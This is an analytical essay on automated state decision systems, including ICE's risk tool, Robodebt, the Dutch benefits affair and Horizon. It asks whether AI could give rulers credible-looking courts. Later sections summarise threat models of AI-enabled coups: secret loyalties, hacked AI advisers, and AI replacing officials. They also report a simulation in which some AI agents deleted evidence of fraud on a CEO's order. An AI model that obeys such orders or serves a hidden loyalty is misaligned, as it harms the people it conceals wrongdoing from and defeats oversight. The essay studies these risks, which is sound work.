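In 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whom to detain during deportation proceedings. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, used government records to work out how the tool made its recommendations. It scored each person's danger to the public and risk of fleeing, sorted both scores into low, medium or high, and used a grid to match the combination to one of four outcomes: release, detention with a chance of bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. Supervisors could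 override any recommendation.

ICE then changed the tool three times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Lowered the score at which someone counted as a medium danger, and treated drug possession as more serious |
| February 2015 | Stopped recommending bond, and based flight risk mainly on when people had entered the country or received a deportation order |
| June 2017 | Stopped recommending release |

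ICE headquarters told its offices that the 2014 changes to its risk assessment tool would bring the tool closer to the decisions officers were already making, so that supervisors would override it less often. ICE had no evidence that people the tool rated low-risk had gone on to commit crimes. After the changes, supervisors who detained someone the tool now rated medium-risk often no longer had to record or explain an override. Because the formula had been changed to match officers' habits, its ratings made those habits look like an assessment of risk.

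The 2015 change made the flight score almost meaningless. Anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 got 14 points, and 9 points meant high risk. Suppose a woman who entered this way has lived for a year at one address with her American husband. She loses a point each for her address, for living with family and for having a citizen spouse, which leaves her with 11, still a high risk. The tool also stopped counting whether someone had absconded before. The cut-off date came from the Obama administration's enforcement priorities and had no particular connection with who was likely to flee.

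Officials had promoted the tool as uniform, transparent and rational, and some scholars and immigrant advocates hoped it would reduce detention. But ICE didn't show the tool's recommendations to detainees, their lawyers or the immigration judges who reviewed detention. So its neutral appearance must have influenced mainly Congress, reformers and perhaps ICE's own officers.

Researchers started requesting records on ICE's risk assessment tool in 2011 and needed more than six years and a lawsuit to get them. The government first replied that it had no documents about how the tool calculated risk. In June 2018, Reuters revealed that the tool had stopped recommending release a year earlier. The government confirmed this and said it had made the change to match an executive order, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

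ICE removed the release option so suddenly that researchers could estimate the tool's effect on human decisions. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers followed recommendations to detain almost as often as before, although the tool could now recommend only detention or a referral. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release against the tool's advice. This is some of the best evidence that whoever edits a tool's recommendations can change what officials do, even when the officials remain free to ignore them.

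Before June 2017, ICE's New York office released or set bond for 47% of the people the tool rated low on both risks. Afterward, that fell to 4%. The office's overall releases fell by about 90%, far more than nationally, so a local policy probably mattered more than the software. When detainees sued, ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. Its lawyers argued that a supervisor made each decision "after using a computerized risk assessment tool," and that leaving the decision to staff was the hallmark of individual treatment.

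In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, federal judge Alvin Hellerstein decided in 2020 that ICE could not credibly dispute what its own data showed. He ordered the New York office to stop applying stricter standards than it had used before June 2017. ICE settled in 2022, but the detainees' lawyers went back to court in March 2025. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, they alleged that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody in the 14 months to February 2025. A judge again ordered ICE to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a statement by some of those lawyers.

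ICE has since claimed much the same power openly, arguing that a 30-year-old law lets it detain anyone who crossed the border illegally, however long ago, without a bond hearing. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that more than 500 federal judges had rejected this view in about 20,000 cases, as had nine of eleven appeals courts. In late September the Supreme Court was about to decide whether to hear the question. An agency that claims it may detain nearly everyone doesn't need a risk score to justify each decision. This fits Porter's argument that numbers matter most to officials who can't simply assert their authority, though one agency is weak evidence for a general rule.

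### Robodebt

Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records, going back to 2010–11. Where it lacked details of fortnightly earnings, it spread the annual income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for people whose earnings had varied.

Suppose a student receives benefits for 13 fortnights and earns nothing, then gets a job and earns 2,000 Australian dollars in each of the other 13. Her annual income is $26,000, so averaging gives $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200, the software concludes that the department overpaid her by

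13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $5,200

She owes nothing. The debt looks convincing because the tax figure and the arithmetic are correct, but the law required the department to assess what she earned in each fortnight. To defend herself, she might have to find five-year-old payslips.

The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported.

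Officials had early warnings. Initial legal advice was that the plan did not comply with the law, and from 2016 a tribunal repeatedly ruled for people who challenged their debts, as a minister later told parliament in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The department continued averaging incomes despite these rulings and never appealed to the tribunal's higher level, where the decisions would have become public. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's finding that not appealing shielded the government from bad publicity. One tribunal member ruled in 2017 that the debts were unenforceable. The official in charge of the department's internal reviews later admitted that she had never read the decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

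The public soon stopped seeing Robodebt as neutral. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, yet the government kept the scheme for almost three more years. It stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, while facing a test case in the Federal Court, and settled a class action the next year.

Some officials also hid the scheme's problems from other parts of government. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC (2026), investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled another department during preparation of a 2015 cabinet submission, and the other misled the national ombudsman in 2017, according to *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament.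 *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator, quotes the inquiry's dismay that the bodies meant to check the government had not hindered the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority ruined families by combining a risk model with a harsh repayment rule. Parents received childcare benefits in advance and had to pay part of the cost themselves. If a family received €10,000 but could not prove it had paid the last €200 of its own share, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back.

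The software learned from earlier files which applications were likely to contain mistakes, gave each new application a risk score, and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International found the following year that staff could not see why the model had selected a file. They therefore had little chance of noticing the bias.

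Much of the harm in the affair, which is often described as an algorithm scandal, had causes other than the algorithm. Fraud investigators treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they used the same childcare agency. The authority based the repayment rule on a strict reading of the law, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld that reading for years. Parents could appeal to independent judges, whose rulings made the rule look more legitimate.

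The lawyer Eva González Pérez began fighting for a group of these parents in 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and a lawyer inside the tax authority warned that the authority had acted unlawfully. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL then pursued the story with the help of two members of parliament. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had applied the rule for too long. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that officials, ministers, legislators and judges had failed the parents, and the government resigned the next month.

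### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999 and 2000, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software from the Japanese company Fujitsu, to calculate how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less than the calculated amount, the self-employed subpostmaster who ran it generally had to pay the difference. Bugs in the software could show a shortfall when no money was missing.

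The Post Office could also bring its own prosecutions, and it brought about 700 of the more than 900 cases linked to Horizon that ended in conviction. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was wrongly convicted of stealing about £74,000 and went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

English law made prosecutions based on computer records hard to defend against. Prosecutors once had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and from 2000 courts presumed that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it hadn't. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence, so a subpostmaster could say that the figures were wrong but usually couldn't show why.

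Investigators look only at branches with shortfalls, so the presumption should rest on how often a shortfall is real, not on the fact that most computers work most of the time. Suppose 11,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, and Horizon creates a serious false shortfall once in every 1,000 balances. It is right 99.9% of the time but still produces 132 false shortfalls a year. If staff steal from 100 branches a year, the software causes 132 of the 232 shortfalls, or 57%.

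The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The Post Office insisted for years afterwards that Horizon was reliable. In 2019 a High Court judge, ruling on a lawsuit by 555 claimants, found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the claimants had struggled to obtain, was important evidence. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021. Parliament cancelled hundreds more in 2024, a few months after a television drama made the scandal famous.

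### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has tried to gain credibility from a machine's supposed incorruptibility. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system with a female avatar in traditional dress, as a minister who would rid public contracts of corruption. That corruption is one of the obstacles to Albania's hope of joining the European Union by 2030. The government's own assurances about its tenders had little credibility, and Porter would expect officials in that position to look for an impersonal method.

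Diella, Albania's virtual minister, has much less legal standing than the title suggests. Albanian ministers must be eligible to sit in parliament, and software is not eligible. The president's decree instead made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, which put him in charge of the system that was supposed to restrain him.

Diella had started in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helps people obtain official documents. It did not yet have power over contracts when Rama announced that role. He said decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step, but the government did not explain how people would supervise it or what would stop someone from manipulating it. In October he announced plans for 83 AI assistants, which he called Diella's "children," one for each of his own party's members of parliament, and serving a single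 party seems inconsistent with being a neutral official.

In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors accused the director of the agency that had developed Diella, and her deputy, of rigging tenders, and a court put both under house arrest. The accusations don't show that anyone tampered with Diella, but they illustrate the weakness of the idea, because the people who configure the software can still take bribes. In early 2026 the actress who had lent the avatar her face and voice took the government to court over how it was using them.

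### What carries over to AI

Unlike Horizon and Robodebt, which were ordinary software, the Dutch risk model learned from data. That makes it the closest of the four to modern AI, though it only produced a score.

These systems shifted the burden of proof, and LLMs could easily do the same. The student had to disprove her debt and the subpostmaster had to disprove his shortfall, while the other side held the records. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, argues that people who can't inspect or challenge a court's software have to rely on their trust in the institution behind it. Many jurors presumably trusted the Post Office more than an accused subpostmaster. Officials would also keep control over the formula, since editing an LLM's instructions can be as easy as removing an option from ICE's menu.

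An LLM's errors may be harder to prove than Robodebt's. A lawyer could explain Robodebt's mistake to a judge in two minutes, and anyone with a calculator could reproduce it. If an LLM had assessed the student's debt, it might have weighed dozens of documents and given a different explanation each time she asked. A court would then have no single rule to declare unlawful. An LLM's polite replies might also have delayed the public anger that Robodebt's crude letters helped cause.

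AI could also help people challenge official decisions. The student could give an LLM her payslips and the debt notice and ask whether the amount was right, and a subpostmaster's lawyer could use one to search thousands of error reports. This would have helped a great deal in Australia, where the flaw was simple, but less against Horizon until a court ordered the Post Office to hand over the records.

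### Why correction took so long

All four systems continued to do harm well after the first serious public warnings.

| System | Early public warning | Main correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's risk tool | June 2018 | Court order for New York, March 2020 | About 2 years, and the improvement didn't last |
| Robodebt | End of 2016 | End of debts based only on averages, November 2019 | About 3 years |
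| Dutch childcare benefits | August 2017 | Council of State's change of course, October 2019 | About 2 years |
| Horizon | May 2009 | High Court judgment, December 2019 | More than 10 years |

The software's neutral appearance explains some of this delay, most of all in the Horizon case, because the law directed courts to trust the computer. ICE cited its tool as evidence that it treated people individually, but the argument failed. In Australia, concealment and the hope of saving money probably mattered more, since critics had recognized by 2016 that the calculation was flawed. Most of the victims were also people whom officials found easy to ignore or suspect, such as welfare recipients, immigrants and shopkeepers accused of theft, and governments have treated such people badly without any software.

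Independent institutions were slow and sometimes made things worse, but they still ended or limited the harm. The Post Office defended Horizon until a judge ruled against it. Australia's government ignored its tribunal for three years and gave way only when a federal court was about to rule. ICE returned to its old practice despite a court order against it, which suggests that a newspaper story alone would have achieved little.

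Under a ruler nobody can check, the subpostmasters could not have forced Fujitsu to reveal its error log, and *Computer Weekly* might not have dared to print their stories. Such a ruler would still have reason to fix a bug that sends loyal shopkeepers to prison, since it does the government no good, and an official who discovers it might be promoted. But nobody at the top would want to correct a tool like ICE's, which was doing what its controllers intended. A ruler might likewise repair Robodebt's arithmetic but keep a formula that quietly cut off benefits to dissidents' families.

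These cases can't show how often automated administration goes wrong. They are famous because they went badly wrong and somebody found out. Benefit systems that pay the right people on time don't attract inquiries, so the sample makes automation look worse than it is. It also leaves out undiscovered abuses, and so overstates how easily officials are caught.

Suppose ten governments introduce unlawful systems in the same year. Within a decade, journalists and courts expose four of them, after five years on average. Anyone studying the known cases would conclude that exposure takes about five years. But the other six systems have already lasted ten years each, so the true average is at least

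(4 × 5 + 6 × 10) / 10 = 8 years

The gap is probably larger in countries without a free press or independent courts. The United States, Australia, the Netherlands and Britain all let people sue the government and publish what they learn, so even the ten-year delay over Horizon happened in a country where it is comparatively easy to expose such failures.

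## Can AI give rulers credible procedure without independent judges?

A ruler can win every political case and still look law-abiding, as long as people judge the political cases by the routine ones. The formula for how far a court's ruling should persuade someone gives an idea of how much the ruler can gain. In that formula, p is the share of government acts that people think are lawful, and q is the chance that the court upholds an unlawful act.

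Suppose citizens bring 2,000 cases against the government in a year, and half of the acts they complain about are lawful. In 1,900 routine cases, over matters such as fines for blocking the pavement, the court upholds only a tenth of the unlawful acts. In the other 100 the ruler cares who wins, and the court upholds everything. The average q is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

Someone who can't tell the routine cases from the political ones should then believe that an act the court upheld was lawful with probability

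0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.145) ≈ 0.87

The government loses 855 routine cases and no political ones. Someone who can tell the two kinds of case apart is 91% confident that the government was in the right when it wins a routine case, but only 50% confident when it wins a political one, the same as if the court had not ruled.

Most people can tell them apart a little. A reader who learns that a journalist has lost a case against the police won't treat that case as if it had been picked at random from all the cases before the court.

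| How likely the reader thinks it is that the case is political | Reader's belief that the upheld act was lawful |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

The ruler therefore gains most from political cases that look ordinary. A court may persuade many people by convicting the journalist of underpaying her taxes, provided they know that it treats other taxpayers fairly, but it will persuade few by convicting her of insulting the president. The ruler also has to keep political cases rare. If they made up 30% of all cases, a reader who couldn't tell which they were would be only 73% confident.

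Rulers can do all of this with human judges, as Russia's do.

### What AI might add

AI could make routine decisions more accurate at low cost. If overworked or bribed judges currently uphold 40% of the unlawful acts in routine cases, a reader who can't tell routine cases from political ones would be 70% confident that a ruling for the government was correct. Software that cut the share of unlawful acts upheld in routine cases to 10% would raise that confidence to 87%, so the ruler would gain credibility in political cases without changing how the court decides them. The government would lose 855 routine cases instead of 570, but many of those losses would be for careless local officials whom the ruler may be glad to see corrected. The people who won those cases would also be better off, which makes this sort of reform hard to oppose.

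A ruler also has to find the political cases before a judge decides them. Court staff in Jiangxi used to spot them haphazardly. An LLM could scan every new file and flag cases that outsiders would take for routine, such as an eviction where the tenant is the brother of a strike leader.

Thin reasoning can also reveal that a ruling is political. If judges explain most of their decisions carefully but write three vague paragraphs when someone has told them what to decide, a lawyer can learn to recognise the pattern. A model can write equally good reasons for both kinds of decision, which would make readers less likely to suspect that a case is political.

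Fewer people might know that anyone had interfered. Suppose that in each of the 100 political cases four people know about the instruction, perhaps an official, a court president, a judge and a clerk, and that each has a 0.5% chance of telling a reporter. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them talks is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Suppose that a hidden instruction in the court's software decides all 100 cases, and only four people know about it. The chance of a leak falls to about 2%, but a leak would expose all 100 cases at once, whereas a clerk exposes only one. The expected number of exposed cases is two either way. Central control makes leaks rarer but much more damaging, so a ruler who expects to survive small leaks might prefer to keep the judges. The engineers may also be more likely to talk than the clerk, because they know about something much worse.

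Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that governments will build their AI systems to keep secrets, so by default these systems won't report wrongdoing. Americans learned of the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because people inside the government spoke up. Officials may therefore come to prefer AI systems for the work they most want to hide.

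### Would people believe a machine that the ruler owns?

People may treat an AI system's decisions as the government's. Egypt's government could let the judges take the blame for ending rent controls. If a model on a government server had made the same ruling, tenants would have had only the government to blame. AI is a poor substitute for a court when the ruler wants distance from an unpopular policy.

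A ruler can keep human judges and have them sign the decisions. China's rule that the judge remains responsible, whatever the software suggests, may exist for good reasons, but it also means that someone other than the ruler takes the blame. A human judge who rarely refuses to sign, working with software that the central authorities control, is therefore a more realistic danger than a robot judge. The ruler still gives up some control under this arrangement, because a judge who has to sign can refuse.

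Without the judges, people also have no reason to be impressed when the government wins. If they know officials can test a case on the model and adjust it before the ruling, they should assume q is 1 in political cases. The 855 routine defeats wouldn't change their minds, because a ruler who wanted to look law-abiding would arrange to lose those anyway.

Investors would probably be the quickest to see the weakness of an AI court that the government can edit. It offers them much the same promise as Egypt's 1971 constitution, which protected property except where the law said otherwise. A government could hand the model to a foreign institution, as some governments send investors' disputes to arbitration abroad, but it would then lose the control that made AI attractive.

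The objection is weaker for people who mostly want an answer. In the Country W experiment, training and explanations raised perceived legitimacy even though nobody could go to court. The formula omits this effect because it treats a ruling only as information about whether an act was lawful. A courteous explanation may win some acceptance from people who have never asked whether anyone could have refused. It is much less certain how long that acceptance would last in a real country, where people can compare their letters.

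A single system also spreads its mistakes. A judge who misreads a regulation harms the people in one courtroom, whereas Robodebt's income averaging produced false debts for hundreds of thousands of people. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Schneier and Sanders are open to independent judges choosing their own AI tools. The American judge Kevin Newsom, for example, has asked AI for a second opinion on what ordinary words in a statute mean. But Schneier and Sanders worry about one company's product dominating the judiciary. If a thousand judges each choose among several tools, anyone who wants to tilt political cases has to corrupt several suppliers and hope that no judge compares their answers.

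A ruler who replaces judges with software has to trust whoever builds it. Forethought warns of "secret loyalties", in which a developer trains a model to serve the developer's interests while it appears to serve the institution that bought it. A president who distrusts judges for having their own opinions might find that a company executive now controls the court's decisions. A government could reduce this risk by building its own model, but it would still have to trust its engineers.

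### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Many of the rulers discussed so far already controlled the state and wanted their courts to make that control look proper. Someone still trying to take control has to get enough people to go along.

Forethought's 2025 report on coups argues that AI could largely remove this problem, because AI that surpassed the best human experts and could operate robots might replace everyone who can now refuse. The report describes three ways in which this could put power in a few hands:

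- A head of state insists that the AI systems replacing soldiers and officials obey the head of state personally.
- A developer gives the systems a secret loyalty, which later generations inherit because the current generation helps to build them.
- A few people have sole access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

Strikes and civil disobedience would then achieve little. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped with the coup, and so would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

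The report says this requires AI far more capable than anything available when it came out. AI has improved a great deal since then, but no government has an army that can operate without soldiers. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a forum post about one of Anthropic's newer models, makes the more modest claim that strong hacking abilities shrink the group needed to disrupt important infrastructure. That is plausible, but shutting down a power grid is much easier than governing the country afterwards.

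The report also covers ordinary coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Coups often succeed because they seem certain to succeed. A colonel who expects everyone else to obey has little reason to refuse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers use so that it tells all those officers at the same time that the coup has broad support.

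The same method could work with legal advice. If every ministry used one AI system to check whether orders were lawful, whoever controlled it could have it approve an emergency decree across all ministries within a minute. Officials who would have argued with a minister's lawyer might accept the system's approval, particularly if it had been right about hundreds of routine questions.

### Losing influence without a coup

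People could also lose control of the state without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens can vote, and partly because the state needs their taxes, their work and their service as soldiers and police. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI supplied the revenue and did the work, that reason would weaken. The paper compares this with governments funded by oil, which tend to be less responsive because they depend less on taxpayers.

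On this account, citizens can lose influence without anyone planning it. A ministry adopts AI because a rival country has, because it is cheaper, or because software doesn't take bribes or build up its own power base. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI to choose which laws to pass, draft them and interpret existing law. Each step might improve public services, and citizens could be safer while having less and less influence.

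Even without independent judges, legal procedure would look legitimate, mostly because people are used to it. They would still vote and judges would still hear cases, so no one would ever have to decide whether to accept a new regime.

The argument is stronger on incentives than on how people would respond to them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been fast, but Lawfare notes that governments adopt software slowly and clumsily. A state that needs its citizens less would not necessarily ignore them. As long as elections decide who controls the AI, voters can punish a government that neglects them. The paper's answer is that AI would also shape what voters believe and make government too complicated for them to criticise. This could happen, but the claim needs its own evidence.

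### Erosion under cover of law

Elected leaders can weaken the checks on their power by legal means. Aziz Huq, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Chicago, told Gultasli, in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, that this is happening in the United States "under the cover of law." He gave three main examples:

- The Supreme Court weakened limits on gerrymandering, in which politicians draw electoral districts to suit their party. Republican states did this first and Democratic states responded, which has left few competitive seats.
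- In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the court accepted that the president may dismiss almost any official in the executive branch. Huq argues that this puts pressure on prosecutors to charge the president's opponents.
- In 2024 the court gave presidents broad immunity from criminal prosecution. Huq thinks that officials below the president now behave as if it covered them too.

Others would describe the same rulings as faithful to the constitution. The Supreme Court argues for presidential control on the grounds that the president and vice-president are the only officials the whole country elects. American judges still often rule against the government, as hundreds have over immigration detention. Huq himself notes that state and local officials run American elections, which makes it much harder for a president to take them over than it was for leaders in Hungary. His examples show how leaders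 can gain power through valid procedures, but not how far the process will go.

Huq worries that AI will speed this up. He says the most significant public uses that researchers have studied so far are in criminal law, social control and national security, where the state already has the most power over people. He finds it very hard to identify large working projects that use AI to help the weaker side in court. The American government also relies on Amazon for much of its computing and on the data company Palantir for many of its predictions, so a few companies gain power along with the state.

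*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that the limits on American presidents were always more practical than constitutional. Harry Truman joked that his successor, Eisenhower, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen. One person can't supervise nearly three million employees. But a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could check every government memo against the president's likely wishes, even on matters no president has time to think about, such as wetland permits and organic labels.

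A modest version of this already exists. In 2025 the Trump administration asked federal employees to accept new conditions or resign, and used a Meta language model to sort their replies. Rozenshtein argues that software that can judge whether someone's work is essential could also judge whether they are loyal. None of this would obviously break American law. Defenders of strong presidential control could call it democratic, because every decision would follow an elected leader's wishes.

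AI could also let governments enforce rules against everyone who breaks them. Legislators often set harsh penalties expecting prosecutors to ignore trivial offences, so complete enforcement would punish people far more than the legislators intended. Yet it might satisfy a constitutional demand for equal treatment better than human discretion does, since it would treat identical offences alike.

Complete enforcement lets a ruler punish opponents while leaving less evidence of bias. If inspectors fine only the traders who signed a petition, anyone can see the stalls they ignored. But suppose opposition volunteers collect signatures at tables on the pavement, while the ruling party advertises on television. The government then uses cameras to fine everyone who blocks a pavement. Every fine is correct and nobody escapes one because of their politics, but the opposition pays most of the money.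 The bias is in the choice of which rule to enforce completely, so a court that reviews fines one at a time will never see it.

### Whom does the ruler still have to convince?

The value of looking lawful depends on whose help the ruler needs.

| Situation | Who has to go along | What legal appearance can do |
|---|---|---|
| A new seizure of power | Soldiers, officials and foreign governments | Give waverers a reason to obey and make success seem certain |
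| Gradual disempowerment | Voters and politicians, mostly by carrying on as before | Make it harder to notice that votes matter less |
| A democracy in decline | Judges, officials and voters | Make a fight over power look like a technical dispute |
| An established party-state | Local officials, litigants and investors | Keep ordinary disputes away from politics |

The appearance of legality may matter more at first as AI replaces the people a ruler depends on, although it seems natural to expect it to matter less.

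Suppose a president wants to close parliament. Of 100 senior officials, 40 would obey any order, 35 would obey only an order that looked lawful, and 25 would refuse regardless.

| Officials the plan needs | Order looks unlawful (40 obey) | Order looks lawful (75 obey) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Fails | Fails |
| 60 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 30 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

When the plan needs 90 officials, it fails even with a favorable court ruling. If AI takes over enough of the work that the plan needs only 60, it succeeds only with the ruling. When it needs 30, it succeeds with or without the ruling. If real officials behave roughly this way, courts will be most valuable to a would-be ruler when government is partly automated, a stage countries are likely to reach long before full automation.

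The example assumes that officials decide separately. In practice, one general who refuses on television might persuade dozens of others to refuse, and a supreme court ruling might persuade dozens to comply again. Both effects make a visible court ruling more important while rulers still need people to carry out their orders.

The ruler also needs permission to automate. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president replaces officials with loyal AI despite resignations and protests in the press. Judges under pressure allow this, and the new system then makes their approval unnecessary.

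Foreign governments are harder to replace. A new regime would want trade, loans and recognition from them, so it would have reason to impress them, as Japan's rulers did in the nineteenth century. But foreign governments often deal with rulers who took power illegally, so this restraint is weak. Forethought worries that it could disappear if AI made one country far stronger than all the others.

### When the officials are machines

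A ruler might also need to convince AI systems that an order is lawful. Forethought mentions that military leaders could use AI to help craft legal justifications that lead other AI systems to support a coup. This would matter only if those systems took into account whether orders were lawful, which some researchers want to ensure.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as a human expert, be designed to obey the law. The proposal is meant to guard against what O'Keefe called "AI henchmen" on a Lawfare podcast, agents that are perfectly loyal to the person giving the orders and willing to break the law for that person.

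Current AI models don't all obey criminal orders. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a chief executive orders an AI agent to delete messages that reveal fraud and violence against a whistleblower. In some responses, the agent ignored or refused the order, and in one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 raised the alarm about a possibly injured employee. In others, the agent deleted the messages, sometimes after reasoning openly about the crime. Because the order was blatantly criminal, the experiment provides little evidence about how an agent would respond to a polite instruction with a court's approval attached, which is what a careful ruler would send.

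An AI agent that follows the law needs a way to determine what the law is when people disagree about it. Forethought considers training AI to predict how a committee such as a court would rule and to act accordingly. It warns that the committee could then stage a coup itself. Human soldiers offer some protection against this, because they would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the right to run the government. Developers could instead have AI predict what judges would say if they acted in good faith, but good faith is hard to define. They could also let the AI interpret the legal text on its own, but someone may then find an unforeseen loophole.

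If most officials were AI agents that deferred to courts, controlling a court would be far more useful to a ruler than it is today. A human official who reads that a court has approved the arrest of an opposition leader may have heard rumors about the judge that cast doubt on the ruling. An agent that relied on the court's overall record might trust the ruling because 95% of the court's cases are routine and it decides those well. Thousands of copies of the agent would make the same mistake. Developers could make agents more suspicious of rulings in political cases, but the agents would then sometimes defy correct rulings.

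Even a ruler who did not depend on anyone else might keep the courts open, because with AI, hearings and written reasons would take almost no money or labor. But if every ruler can easily produce two careful pages of reasons, people can learn little from those pages about how their ruler governs.

### How far does China's experience apply?

China is good evidence that central control of routine justice is technically feasible. Other governments could copy its supervision platforms, deviation alerts and drafting software.

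China also shows that a powerful party may not want to replace its judges. The party has the technology to try and faces few legal obstacles, yet China's highest court insists that humans decide cases. Perhaps the models still make too many mistakes, or perhaps the party likes having judges to blame. Both explanations fit the evidence. If accuracy is the obstacle, the rule should loosen in the next few years as the models improve, but it should stay if the party wants judges to blame.

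The Chinese Communist Party had controlled the courts for decades before it automated them. Chinese judges could rarely defy national leaders, so AI had little of that independence to remove. Researchers can mostly hope to measure its effects on local interference and on how consistently courts rule. The Chinese case can't show them what would happen to judges who are used to striking down a government's orders.

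The party may also need its courts less than other rulers would, because Chinese people tend to trust the central government more than the courts. A leader whom people distrust could therefore find a compliant court more tempting than China's example suggests.

Chinese courts spent decades computerising, with the help of willing staff and companies. Someone who had just seized power would have only days or weeks to convince people and would have to use whatever software was already there. The history of coups is probably a better guide to that situation than Chinese courts are.

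Egypt and the American immigration agency seem closer than China to the case of a democracy in decline. Mubarak tamed a strong court through his appointments, and ICE changed its officers' decisions by editing a menu. A democratic government might build a court platform to settle small claims faster, with honest officials choosing which cases count as similar and which files to flag. The next government could keep the platform and replace the officials. China's experience doesn't show how that would turn out, because the same party has run its courts throughout.

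## How can outsiders tell a fair procedure from one that only looks fair?

An LLM can write careful reasons for any verdict, so outsiders can learn more from how a court treats the cases a government badly wants to win than from the reasons it gives in its judgments. Evidence is more useful when the government would find it hard to fake.

| What to check | Data an outsider needs | How a government can game it |
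|---|---|---|
| How often the government loses, and in which cases | Every claim, including those the court rejected or the parties settled | Lose trivial cases |
| Whether courts publish all their decisions | A public list of case numbers, updated as people file | Withhold sensitive judgments, or never register the case |
| Whether anyone outside the hierarchy sees overrides | The software's output, the final decision, and who changed what | Phone the judge, or edit the software so that nobody needs to override it |
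| Whether people can reach a human who can reverse the decision | Requests, waiting times, reversals and the reviewers' later careers | Give reviewers no time, or punish those who reverse |
| Whether lawyers can challenge the software itself | The model version, its instructions and its legal database | Claim trade secrecy, or show lawyers a different copy |
| Whether one body controls the model, the law and the appointments | Contracts, access permissions and appointment records | Divide the powers among bodies that answer to the same person |

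### Counting the government's defeats

Suppose people bring 1,000 lawsuits against a government in a year. Traders contest 990 fines of 500 yuan each, and villagers contest ten seizures of farmland worth 10 million yuan each. The court cancels 300 of the fines and upholds all ten seizures. The government has lost 30% of its cases, which may look fair, but those cases involved only 0.15% of the money at stake.

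The money at stake is a poor measure of how much a case matters to the government when a journalist may go to prison. Before the court rules, researchers could instead ask local lawyers and reporters to list the cases that matter most to the government and predict each result on the law alone. If the lawyers and reporters make the list afterwards, they may leave out cases the government lost because they assume it didn't care much about them.

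A government could still win every case on such a list by luck. If it had a 10% chance of losing each of 20 cases, independently, it would win all 20 about 12% of the time. With 50 cases the chance falls to 0.5%, but a small country may take years to have 50 such cases.

A government that knows about the list may decide to lose one or two of the cases on it. It would still be giving something up, but only if it obeys the rulings, so researchers should also check whether the villagers got their land back.

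### Finding the missing judgments

The number of court judgments published online in China has fallen, but nobody can tell from that number which ones are missing. A court could solve this by numbering its cases in order and publishing the list as people file them.

Without such a list, researchers could collect case numbers from 200 people who sued over loans and 200 who sued over land. If judgments were online for 95% of the loan cases but only 40% of the land cases, the court would probably be hiding something, unless far more of the land cases had ended in a settlement. The court could also refuse to register a claim, so lawyers would need to keep their own record of the claims they tried to file.

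### Who sees the overrides

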